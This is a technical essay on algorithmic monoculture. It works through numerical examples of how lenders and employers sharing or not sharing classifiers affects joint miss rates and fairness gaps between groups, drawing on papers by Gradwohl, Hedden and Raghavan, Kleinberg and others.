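Separate checks miss the joint gap partly because they count offers, and one borrower can have two. Counting loans avoids this double counting if each borrower takes only one. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) studies markets in which each consumer chooses one firm or none. It defines a firm as locally fair if the firm attracts nearly the same share of every group, and a market as globally fair if nearly the same share of every group ends up with no firm. Because each consumer is counted once, the firms' shares of a group and the share left without a firm add up to 100%. If two firms each serve exactly 45% of each group, the remaining 10% of each group has no firm.

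Each of the two lenders offers a loan to 900 of every 1,000 qualified borrowers in either group. Suppose borrowers with two offers split evenly between the lenders. In group 0, all 900 have two offers, so each lender makes 450 loans. In group 1, 810 have two offers and 180 have only one, 90 from each lender, so each lender makes 405 + 90 = 495 loans. A separate audit of each lender's offers finds no difference between the groups, but each lender's loan rate differs by 4.5 percentage points, and the two differences add up to the 9-point gap.

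This gives a regulator some chance of noticing a joint gap without tracing individuals from lender to lender. The signal would be rough, because one group may turn down more offers for other reasons, such as a better rate at a third lender. The regulator would also need to estimate how many people in each group were qualified, including those who never got a loan.

### More than two lenders

Now let n lenders use the vendor's classifier for group 0 while making independent mistakes in group 1. A qualified borrower from group 0 whom one lender refuses will be refused by all of them, so the joint miss rate stays at β. In group 1 it is βⁿ, because all n lenders have to make separate mistakes about the same person. The joint gap is β − βⁿ. In percentage points:

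| Miss rate of each lender | 2 lenders | 3 lenders | 5 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 21.0 | 27.3 | 29.8 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 | 46.9 |

Gradwohl and colleagues describe this as competition making inequality worse. A new lender gives qualified borrowers in group 1 another chance at a loan, while those in group 0 get the same decision as before. Group 0 is no worse off. Someone who cares only about how many people have no loan would welcome the new lender, but someone who cares about equality between groups might not.

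In group 0, the share of qualified borrowers who get no offer depends on the number of different classifiers. If ten lenders all use the vendor, that share is 10%. If one of them switches to an equally accurate classifier with independent errors, the share falls to 1%, the same as if five lenders used one vendor and five used another. A single lender can reduce the share this much only if it has enough money to lend to the people the other nine refuse.

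Gradwohl and colleagues also work out the largest possible joint gap for n lenders, and here their formula needs a correction. The largest gap occurs when one group has the highest joint miss rate that the separate miss rates allow and the other has the lowest. The highest is the smallest of the lenders' miss rates. For the lowest, both the May 2025 preprint and the poster for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, print max(0, Σβ − 1), where Σβ is the sum of the miss rates. This is right for two lenders but not for more. The correct expression is:

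max(0, Σβ − (n−1))

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives this general version of the lower limit used earlier for two lenders. Each lender accepts a share 1 − β of the qualified borrowers, so the share with at least one offer cannot exceed the sum of these shares, which is n − Σβ. The share with no offer is therefore at least 1 − (n − Σβ), or Σβ − (n − 1), and the lower limit is zero if that number is negative.

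The difference matters when there are many lenders. With eleven lenders that each miss 10%, the printed expression gives a minimum joint miss rate of 10%, which is also the maximum, so no joint gap would be possible. The correct minimum is zero. Gradwohl and colleagues' own formula, β − βⁿ, gives a gap of almost 10 percentage points if these lenders share a vendor for group 0 and make independent mistakes in group 1. The theorem for two lenders and the shared-vendor calculation are unaffected.

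With three or more lenders, an auditor also cannot work out the joint miss rate from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified borrowers, and the mistakes of any two are independent. If all three are fully independent, they all refuse 1 qualified borrower in 1,000. But with the same pairwise correlations, the number could be anywhere from 0, if the third lender never refuses the people whom the other two both refuse, to 10, if it always does. The auditor therefore has to count the qualified borrowers whom all three refuse.

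### Lenders that serve different borrowers

So far we have assumed that every borrower applies to every lender. In practice, a lender may have no branches in some areas, or may advertise mainly to certain customers. Gradwohl and colleagues show that these differences in access can create a joint gap even if the classifiers' mistakes are independent in both groups.

Suppose every qualified borrower applies to at least one of two lenders, and let γ be the share of a group's qualified borrowers who apply to both. Each lender misses a share β of its own applicants in either group. Borrowers who apply to both lenders go without a loan with probability β², and those who apply to one with probability β. The group's joint miss rate is therefore:

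γβ² + (1−γ)β = β − γβ(1−β)

The joint gap, which is the difference between the two groups' joint miss rates, is β(1−β)|γ₀ − γ₁|. If each lender misses 10% of qualified borrowers, and 80% of qualified borrowers in group 1 but 30% in group 0 apply to both lenders, the joint miss rates are 2.8% for group 1 and 7.3% for group 0. The gap is 4.5 percentage points, half as large as in the shared-vendor example, even though no two classifiers have anything in common.

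Having only one lender to apply to has the same effect as having two lenders that always agree. The two causes combine in a simple way. If the mistakes have correlation ρ among the people who apply to both, the joint miss rate becomes:

**J = β − γ(1−ρ)β(1−β)**

The product γ(1−ρ) measures how much the second lender helps. It is 1 if everyone applies to both lenders and the lenders' mistakes are independent, and 0 if nobody applies to both or the mistakes are identical. Group differences in γ and ρ can cancel out. Suppose 80% of group 0 apply to both lenders and the correlation is 0.5, while 40% of group 1 apply to both and the correlation is zero. The product is 0.4 in both groups, so there is no joint gap, although an auditor who measured only correlations would predict one.

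Responsibility is harder to assign here than with a shared vendor. Dwork and Ilvento make a similar point about students, whose chances of getting into at least one college depend on how many they apply to. An auditor could reasonably ask a lender why it does not advertise in some neighbourhoods, but not why its customers did not also try a competitor. An audit limited to people who applied to both lenders would miss this source of inequality, while an audit of everyone would have to separate it from the effect of shared mistakes before anyone could decide what to do.

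### When a worse model leaves fewer people without a loan

Besides missing a joint gap, separate audits can count against a change that would help the disadvantaged group.

Suppose each lender in the shared-vendor example stops using the vendor and trains its own model for group 0. Neither has much data on the group, so each new model misses 25% of qualified borrowers instead of 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.25², or 6.25%, down from 10%. The gap between the two groups' joint miss rates falls from 9 percentage points to 5.25. But each lender now misses 25% of qualified borrowers in group 0 and 10% in group 1, so both fail the equal opportunity test they used to pass.

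The change would still help if the new models had even higher miss rates, up to a break-even point of about 31.6%. That is the square root of 0.10, because two independent models with that miss rate would both refuse 10% of qualified borrowers. With three lenders, the break-even rate would be the cube root of 0.10, about 46%.

A regulator who relied on separate audits would tell both lenders to go back to the vendor. Relatedly, Gradwohl and colleagues found that adjusting biased classifiers to pass separate audits can increase the joint gap.

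The example depends on some generous assumptions, such as counting only whether a borrower gets at least one offer. Of 10,000 qualified borrowers in group 0, the vendor's classifier leaves 9,000 with two offers and 1,000 with none. The weaker models leave 5,625 with two offers, 3,750 with one and 625 with none. With the weaker models, 375 more people get at least one offer, but 3,375 fewer get two. If borrowers can use a second offer to get a lower interest rate, the loss may outweigh the gain.

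Independence is also a strong assumption for two models trained to judge the same group. If each model has a miss rate of 25%, their joint miss rate is 0.0625 + 0.1875ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The joint rate reaches 10% when ρ is only 0.2. In Dwork and Ilvento's group A, the miss rate was also 25%, and the correlation was one third because half the applicants were harder to recognise. If the qualified borrowers in group 0 were a similar mixture, 12.5% of them would get no loan under the weaker models, compared with 10% under the vendor's.

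Borrowers who apply to only one lender are also worse off, because their chance of a wrongful refusal rises from 10% to 25%. By the combined formula, the change reduces the joint miss rate only if γ(1−ρ) exceeds 0.8. Even if the lenders' mistakes were fully independent, more than 80% of the qualified borrowers in group 0 would have to apply to both lenders. The example shows that separate audits can lead to the wrong conclusion, but a regulator would need evidence about correlation and overlap before encouraging lenders to use weaker models.

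### Wrongful approvals

Joint miss rates also leave out unqualified applicants, who, like qualified ones, are more likely to be approved when they have extra chances. Suppose each lender in the original example approves 10% of unqualified borrowers. In group 0, where both lenders use the vendor's classifier, they approve the same people, so 10% of unqualified borrowers can get a loan. In group 1, where the lenders' mistakes are independent, 19% can get one, since the chance that both lenders refuse is 0.9², or 81%.

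Both lenders would also pass the stricter equalized odds test, because each wrongly approves 10% of unqualified borrowers in both groups. Applying to two independent lenders works somewhat like facing a lower threshold, because fewer qualified borrowers go without a loan and more unqualified borrowers can get one. Whether that is better overall depends on how many applicants are qualified and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A loan that someone cannot repay costs the lender money and can ruin the borrower's credit record.

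The switch to weaker models looks less attractive once these loans are included. If each new model wrongly approved 25% of unqualified borrowers in group 0, again independently, about 44% of those borrowers could get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 10% under the vendor's classifier.

Wrongful approvals can also make one group look riskier than it is. Suppose each group in the original example has 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified applicants, and everyone with an offer takes one loan. In group 0, the lenders together make 1,000 loans, including 100 to people who will not repay, so the default rate is 10%. In group 1, they make 1,180 loans, including 190 to people who will not repay, so the default rate is 16%. Both groups have the same number of qualified applicants, and each lender's classifier is equally accurate in both. But a lender that compared its own default rates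 would conclude that group 1 was riskier.

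## The case that shared errors need not do harm

The lenders in the earlier examples could make as many loans as they liked. When they stopped sharing a classifier, fewer qualified borrowers went without a loan, partly because the lenders approved more people in total. An employer with 50 vacancies can't hire more than 50 people, so if it hires someone whom another firm wrongly rejected, it has one fewer job for everyone else.

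Hedden and Raghavan base their defence of monoculture on this limit. They compare it with polyculture, in which each firm uses a different algorithm. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each, and the firms hire in turn, each taking its highest-ranked candidate among those still available. If all the firms use the same ranking, the first firm's runner-up is the second firm's top remaining candidate, so someone rejected by the first firm can still be hired by another. Ten people end up without a job, the same number as if the firms used 90 different rankings.

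The worry that a shared algorithm shuts more people out depends on a fixed pass mark. If firms use different algorithms (polyculture) and hire everyone who scores above 70, the independent scores give each person several chances to pass, so more people find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this comparison assumes more jobs under polyculture, and they see no reason to expect different algorithms to create them. They acknowledge that firms with the same ranking may all pursue the same few candidates, so that some searches fail.

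They extend the argument to colleges, which have a limited number of places, and, as a first approximation, to lending, because creditors have limited money. The comparison seems weaker for lending. A bank that finds more people who will repay can probably raise more money to lend them, whereas a firm that finds more good accountants does not usually need more accountants.

Creel argues in an unpublished manuscript that applicants lose something when software screens them out before a recruiter considers them, regardless of who gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an interview can be useful practice, but they think human consideration is worth little to most applicants who never get the job, especially if they never learn that anyone considered them.

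### Who ends up without a job

Monoculture and polyculture may leave the same number of people jobless, but probably not the same people, and one group could suffer more under monoculture. Suppose again that 100 people apply for 90 jobs, and ten of them belong to one group. Under monoculture, the whole group goes without work only if the shared algorithm ranks all ten at the bottom. Under polyculture, this outcome would be far less likely if all 90 algorithms had to rank all ten at the bottom, but they do not have to.

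Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate can lose out under polyculture without coming last in any ranking. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice, B gets no job even though both firms ranked B second.

Whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for a group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If nothing is known about them, so that every ranking is equally likely, the risk is the same. With three candidates and two jobs, a given candidate gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third in both cases. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, only polyculture can exclude a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan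 find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others.

In these cases, every member of a group is excluded, which is much rarer than a joint gap. An algorithm that lowers a group's scores somewhat may leave 30% of its members jobless, compared with 10% of everyone else. The argument about extreme rankings does not show whether monoculture makes such differences larger or smaller.

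Monoculture makes discrimination easier to find. An auditor who has the shared ranking and the number of jobs can work out who will be hired. Under polyculture, the result also depends on the order in which firms hire. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, and each hires one person. B is not hired if Firm 1 chooses first, and C is not hired if Firm 2 does.

Another objection is that monoculture might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that a change at the bottom of a shared ranking always changes who is jobless. Under polyculture, rankings can change without changing who is jobless. If the two firms that ranked the candidates A, B, C and C, B, A both reverse their rankings the following year, they hire A and C again, and B remains jobless.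 Polyculture can therefore also keep the same people jobless, but how often either system does so depends on how real rankings change.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether fairness requires giving everyone some chance of a job, which a fixed shared ranking would not do. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with unequal claims to a scarce good should have unequal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, polyculture may not come closer to the ideal. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one for certain is closer to those figures than tossing a coin.

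### When a more accurate algorithm leads to worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm. They show that the algorithm can be each firm's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

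An invented example with three candidates, one good and two equally weak, shows how this can happen. A private ranking puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The shared algorithm is more accurate, putting her first 62% of the time, second 26% and last 12%.

If both firms use private rankings, the first to hire gets the good candidate with probability 0.60. If it takes a weak candidate instead, the second firm hires the good one if it ranks her first (0.60), or if it ranks her second and its top choice is already taken (half of 0.25), for a total of 0.725. One of the firms therefore hires her with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.725 = 0.89. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, who include the good one with probability 0.88.

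Since the order of hiring is random, each firm has these chances of getting the good candidate:

| The firm uses | Other firm uses a private ranking | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| The shared algorithm | 46.0% | 44.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 44.0% instead of 44.5%. Two people get jobs either way, but the chance that both firms miss the good candidate rises from 11% to 12%. With a fixed number of jobs, the number of people left out stays the same, but the joint miss rate can still rise because more of those left out may be qualified.

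Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate a ranking puts first must be better on average than the one it puts second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose competitor uses it is indifferent between using it and using a private ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would by switching to a private ranking alone. It would do better if its competitor switched too, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still do worse than if neither used it.

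The reported losses from sharing an algorithm are modest. In one case with two firms and three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using its competitor's ranking than using its own equally accurate one. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' private rankings, everyone benefits from using it.

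### Many firms and a common cutoff

Sharing a score can do much more harm when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value, but firms see only a score, the value plus random noise. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score for an applicant, while under polyculture each firm has its own score with independent noise. Applicants differ in which firms they prefer. The outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than what they got.

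In this model, every firm has the same cutoff. An applicant gets a job under monoculture if their single score is above the cutoff, and under polyculture if their highest score is above it. The cutoff adjusts until the jobs are exactly filled, so it is lower under monoculture, where applicants have only one chance to pass it. This is why a shared algorithm does not increase the number of people without work.

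Peng and Garg prove that with enough firms, polyculture gives jobs almost exclusively to the best applicants, even if each firm's scores are very noisy. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, but Bob has a 25% chance of beating her on any one score. As the number of scores grows, the chance that Bob's highest score exceeds Alice's highest falls towards zero. Under monoculture, adding firms adds no new scores, so the errors stay the same and good applicants keep losing out to worse ones.

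This holds only if the noise rarely produces extreme scores, as with normally distributed noise. If extreme scores are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result by Peng and Garg that polyculture does no better than choosing at random in this case when there are very many firms.

The results are more mixed for applicants. Under monoculture, a person who gets an offer from one firm gets one from all of them, so everyone who finds work gets their first choice. Under polyculture, many people have to settle for a firm lower on their list. A good applicant may therefore have a better chance of getting some job under polyculture, but a better chance of getting their first choice under monoculture.

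Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can afford more applications. If each firm makes offers to 30% of its applicants, someone who applies to five firms with independent scores has an 83% chance of at least one offer, compared with 30% for someone who applies to one. With a shared score, both have a 30% chance. Peng and Garg note that US college applications cost up to $100 each. They also note that in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared admissions form, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

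Peng and Garg say that their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias. Every applicant in their model faces the same kind of noise.

### How much firms can lose by choosing freely

Nobody forces firms to use the same algorithm. A firm that expects its competitors to overlook good people can look for those people with a different test. Hedden and Raghavan therefore expect competition to limit the damage. They rely on a bound from *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026).

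The price of anarchy is the highest total quality of hires that the firms could achieve by coordinating which rankings they use, divided by the total in the worst situation where no firm would gain by changing its ranking alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most two, for any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings.

The proof divides the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups. The first group contains those who, in the worse arrangement, have already been hired by an earlier firm when their own firm's turn comes. If they account for at least half of the best total, the worse arrangement's total is also at least half of the best, because it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as if it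 hired the same person as in that arrangement, when that person is still available. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

The bound allows a large loss, and Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case that comes close to that limit. Many firms choose from a huge pool that contains only two useful candidates, one slightly better than the other. One shared ranking always puts the better candidate first and everyone else in random order. Another puts both useful candidates near the top. If all the firms use the first ranking, they almost certainly miss the second candidate and lose nearly half of the possible total, yet no firm gains by switching alone. The best arrangement is also a monoculture, in which all the firms use the second ranking, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong shared ranking.

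The bound holds only if a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the others. A biased algorithm may fail this condition when it compares people from different groups. If the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1−δ)². This is 2 when there is no bias, about 2.6 when δ is 0.2, and 5 when δ is 0.5. With arbitrary rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

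The bound also depends only on the quality of the people hired, so it would be the same if every qualified person who wasn't hired came from one group. Competition may help groups least when firms have too little data on them to train their own classifiers, as with group 0 in the two-lender example.

### One model built from many

Polyculture's advantage is that its firms have more information between them. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm could use all of that information if it were an ensemble, a single model that combines the scores of many. In principle, an ensemble can always match polyculture, since it could reproduce the decisions the separate algorithms would lead to.

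An error correlation of 1 is much less serious when the shared model makes few errors of the kind that matter. Suppose the two lenders have independent classifiers that each miss 10% of qualified borrowers, so that both lenders reject 1% of them. If both switch to one model that approves anyone either classifier would approve, that model also misses 1%. The joint miss rate stays the same even though the two lenders' errors are now identical. But if each of the old classifiers wrongly approved 10% of unqualified borrowers, both lenders would now approve 19% of them.

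Hedden and Raghavan tested ensembles in simulated hiring markets with 1,000 candidates. They drew each candidate's true value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each score from one with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all the firms saw the same noisy score. In polyculture, each firm saw its own noisy score. In ensemble monoculture, all the firms saw the average of the polyculture scores.

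They ran one version in which firms hired one person each in random order, and another in which each firm filled ten jobs at once and a standard procedure produced a stable matching. They scored results from 0, if firms hired the worst possible candidates, to 1, if firms hired the best. Averaged over 1,000 runs, ensemble monoculture did best for every number of firms in both versions. Polyculture was close behind, and ordinary monoculture came last.

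The ranking makes sense because averaging independent scores removes most of the noise. With 25 firms, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. Under polyculture, the same 25 scores exist, but each firm uses only its own.

Assuming that the noise is independent favors both polyculture and the ensemble. If the noise in any two firms' scores had a correlation of 0.3, the average of 25 scores would still have noise of about 0.29. Hedden and Raghavan consider independence implausible for people as well as algorithms. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Correlated errors reduce polyculture's advantage over ordinary monoculture, but they also leave the ensemble with mistakes that averaging cannot remove.

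In a second set of simulations, firms chose among 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. They always took the available person who looked best, and everyone then saw how well each hire performed. A firm that hires this way may never discover that someone who started poorly is excellent. Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore is perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. Polyculture again beat ordinary monoculture, both in how well its hires performed and in how well the final records identified the best candidates. The ensemble's hires performed much better than polyculture's, and its records were about equally informative.

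Building an ensemble is harder than simulating one. If one employer uses a personality test and another searches social media, a vendor would have to collect both kinds of data to combine them. To combine human managers' judgements, it would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. The simulations therefore support a well-built shared model but count against the simpler kind of monoculture, in which one ordinary product replaces many.

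### Two cases in which correlation helps

Using the joint miss rate assumes that one offer is enough for a borrower. Gradwohl and colleagues also consider borrowers who value a second offer. In their model, two offers are worth k times as much as one, so the second offer is worthless if k is 1 and worth as much as the first if k is 2.

For two lenders that both satisfy equal opportunity, take a group with error correlation ρ. The share of qualified borrowers with two offers is (1−β₁)(1−β₂) + ρσ₁σ₂. The share with exactly one is β₁(1−β₂) + β₂(1−β₁) − 2ρσ₁σ₂. Counting each pair of offers as k and each single offer as 1, the part of the group's average benefit that depends on the correlation is (k−2)ρσ₁σ₂. Everything else is the same in both groups, so the gap between them is:

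**σ₁σ₂|(k−2)(ρ₀−ρ₁)|**

When k is 1, this is the joint gap from before. In the shared-vendor example, 900 borrowers in group 0 had two offers, compared with 810 in group 1, where another 180 had one. With a single offer worth 1, the total benefit for each group is:

| Value of two offers (k) | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 990 |
| 1.5 | 1,350 | 1,395 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,610 |

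At k = 2, the gap disappears. Above that, the group with the shared classifier is better off, but this requires a second offer to be worth more than the first. That could happen if a worker with one offer has to accept a wage barely better than unemployment, while two competing offers raise the wage sharply. For someone who needs a mortgage, the first offer probably matters much more. But the gap still halves if the second offer is worth half as much as the first.

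Correlation also helps when one bad result is enough to cause harm. Suppose five companies each run a fraud check that wrongly flags 5% of honest customers, and a single flag freezes a customer's accounts. If the checks make independent mistakes, the chance of avoiding all five flags is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so 22.6% of honest customers lose access to their accounts. If all five companies use the same check, only 5% do.

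Out of 1,000 honest customers, the checks produce 250 wrong flags whether they are independent or shared. Independent checks spread the flags over about 226 people, while a shared check gives five flags each to 50 people. A borrower who needs only one approval, as in the example of the two lenders, benefits when mistakes fall on different people. But a customer who must pass every check is safer when they fall on the same people. If the companies shared a check for group 0 but used independent ones for group 1, group 1 would be over four times as likely to suffer a wrongful freeze. An auditor therefore has to know whether people need one favourable decision or all of them before treating a higher correlation as a harm.

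### When only one group shares a model

In their argument about a fixed number of jobs, Hedden and Raghavan compare a market where everyone faces one algorithm with a market where everyone faces many. In the shared-vendor example, only group 0 faces a shared model, which can also happen when the number of jobs is fixed.

Suppose 100 equally qualified people from each group apply to two firms with 50 jobs each. Half of each group prefers each firm, and everyone would rather have either job than none. Both firms use the same cutoff, and each makes offers to the same share p of each group. Group 0 has one score that both firms use, so 100p of its members get offers. Group 1 has independent scores at the two firms. A share (1−p)² of its members gets no offer, which leaves 100(2p − p²) with at least one. The firms need to fill 100 jobs between them:

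100p + 100(2p − p²) = 100

Dividing by 100 and rearranging gives p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Each firm therefore makes offers to 38.2% of each group, but 38 people from group 0 and 62 from group 1 get jobs. The ratio is 0.62, well below four-fifths, although each firm's own offers have an impact ratio of 1.00.

The same calculation for the two uniform markets shows what changes:

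| How the firms score applicants | Offers per firm, each group | Group 0: first choice, second choice, no job | Group 1: first choice, second choice, no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for both groups | 29.3% | 29, 21, 50 | 29, 21, 50 |
| Shared score for group 0 only | 38.2% | 38, 0, 62 | 38, 24, 38 |
| Shared score for both groups | 50% | 50, 0, 50 | 50, 0, 50 |

In every row, 100 people have no job, as Hedden and Raghavan would predict. But their assumption that firms judge everyone in the same way fails in the middle row. If every ranking is equally likely, any two candidates are interchangeable, so no group has a higher risk than another. Here the groups have equal scores at each firm, but only members of group 1 get a fresh chance at one firm after failing at the other.

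The limit on jobs also makes group 0 worse off than a fixed cutoff would suggest. If everyone starts with independent scores and group 0 is then given a shared score, 29 people from group 0 and 50 from group 1 have offers at the old cutoff, leaving 21 jobs empty. The firms lower the cutoff to fill them, and 9 go to group 0 and 12 to group 1. Group 1 then has 12 more jobs than with independent scores, and group 0 has 12 fewer. When lenders could make unlimited loans, a second chance for group 1 did not reduce the number of loans to group 0.

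A separate audit could detect this if it counted hires instead of offers. Each firm hires about 19 people from group 0 and 31 from group 1, which gives the same ratio of 0.62. But the firm could fairly reply that it made offers to both groups at the same rate and that more people from group 0 went to its competitor. To hire equally from both groups while keeping the shared score, each firm would have to make offers to 50% of group 0 and 29% of group 1. The impact ratio of its offers would then be 0.59, which would fail a four-fifths test.

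This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, prove it for a large population applying to two colleges with fewer places than applicants. If two groups have the same distribution of scores at each college, members of the group whose scores are more correlated are more likely to go without a place. When one group's correlation rises, more of its members go without a place and fewer members of every other group do. The result also holds for more than two colleges if they are similar enough, and simulations showed the same pattern more generally.

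Castera and colleagues also find a benefit from correlation. Raising it for either group lowers the cutoffs, so more people in both groups get their first choice. In the table, the number rises from 29 to 38 in each group when only group 0 has a shared score. The two groups have the same chance of a first choice if their scores at each college are equally good, so the whole difference between them in the table comes from the 24 people in group 1 who get their second choice.

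The group whose rankings are more correlated need not be the one that is already disadvantaged. In Chile, schools give priority to applicants with a sibling already enrolled. This usually helps a child at only one school, so it makes the schools' rankings less alike. In 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6% of other students. Castera and colleagues also discuss colleges that let applicants decide whether to submit a standardised test score. Seeing the same score makes colleges agree more about the applicants who submit one, so members of a group that submits scores more often could be more likely to end up without a place, even if they score as well as everyone else.

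## Whether correcting each model makes the whole fairer

When a separate audit finds that a classifier misses more qualified people in one group, the usual next step is to correct the classifier. The case for separate audits depends on the assumption that correcting each model makes the whole market fairer, which is true in simple cases. Suppose two lenders each miss 20% of qualified borrowers in one group and 10% in the other, and their mistakes are independent. The joint miss rate, which is the share of qualified borrowers missed by both lenders, is 4% in the first group and 1% in the second. If both lenders reduce the first group's miss rate to 10% and their mistakes stay independent, the joint miss rate is 1% in both groups.

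Gradwohl and colleagues show that correcting both lenders' models can also widen the joint gap. A correction can change how many qualified people each lender misses and how often the two lenders miss the same people, but a separate audit of each lender checks only how many it misses.

### Adjusting a classifier after training

Their examples use post-processing, a method from Hardt and colleagues that changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it. The adjusted classifier may use only the model's original output, the applicant's group and a random draw. If the original output is yes or no, the lender chooses four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of group and original answer. For example, it can halve its misses in one group by tossing a coin for each applicant the model refused in that group and approving those who get heads. It can't limit the coin tosses to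 qualified applicants, because it doesn't know who they are. Several adjustments may equalise the miss rates, and Hardt and colleagues choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

A lender that has scores can equalise miss rates by using a different cutoff for each group, without randomising any decisions. Software may still randomise decisions near the cutoff to make the rates match exactly. The user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source package that Gradwohl and colleagues used in their experiments, includes an example model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. The adjusted model flags every woman with a score above 0.110 and, at random, 37% of women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the decision depends almost entirely on a single cutoff of 0.104.

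Post-processing requires the firm to know each applicant's group when it decides. According to the guide, separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) under US law. A lender could therefore break one rule against discrimination while trying to satisfy another.

### A correction that opens a gap

In Gradwohl and colleagues' main example, each lender misses 10% of qualified borrowers in group 0 and 20% in group 1. The error correlation is 1 in group 0 and 0.375 in group 1. The formula for two classifiers gives these joint miss rates:

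Group 0: 0.10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.10

Group 1: 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10

Both lenders fail the equal opportunity test because each rejects a larger share of qualified applicants in group 1 than in the other group. But these mistaken rejections overlap less in group 1, so the share of qualified applicants rejected by both lenders is the same in each group.

Now each lender tosses a coin for every group 1 applicant its model refused, and approves half of them. Its miss rate in group 1 falls to 10%, so it passes the test. Of 1,000 qualified borrowers in group 1, 100 were originally refused by both models. If the lenders toss separate coins, only the 25 who lose both tosses stay without a loan. The joint miss rate in group 1 is now 2.5%, compared with 10% in group 0, so the correction has opened a gap of 7.5 percentage points. If the lenders somehow shared one toss for each borrower,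 50 of the 100 would stay without a loan and the gap would be 5 points.

Adjusting cutoffs instead of using coin flips has a similar effect. If the two lenders' scores for qualified borrowers in group 1 follow a joint normal distribution with the same starting rates, lowering both cutoffs enough to halve each lender's misses reduces the joint miss rate to about 3.9% and leaves a gap of about 6 points.

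No qualified borrower is worse off after any of these corrections. Group 0 gets the same decisions as before, and at least 50 more of every 1,000 people in group 1 can get a loan. Anyone who objects to the result therefore has to object to the inequality itself. The objection would be stronger if the number of loans or jobs were fixed, because extra offers to group 1 would then mean fewer offers to other applicants.

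### Correcting by refusing more people

The lenders could also pass their audits by treating group 0 worse. If each lender randomly refuses one in nine of the group 0 applicants its model approved, its miss rate there rises from 10% to 20%, the same as in group 1. The table gives the number of people whom both lenders refuse, out of 1,000 qualified borrowers in each group:

| Correction | Group 0 | Group 1 | Joint gap (points) |
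|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Approve more of group 1, separate tosses | 100 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Approve more of group 1, shared toss | 100 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Refuse more of group 0, separate draws | 111 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Refuse more of group 0, shared draw | 200 | 100 | 10.0 |

An auditor who ranked the four corrections by joint gap would choose the third, although the one with the second-largest gap does the most good. The third correction leaves 11 more people in group 0 without a loan and helps no qualified borrower in either group.

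In the third correction, each lender draws its 100 extra refusals in group 0 at random, so only 11 of them fall on the same people. The 100 original refusals come from the models, and all of them still coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes between shared errors that come from the training data and errors that come from an algorithm's own randomness. Fresh random draws can make errors of the second kind fall on different people.

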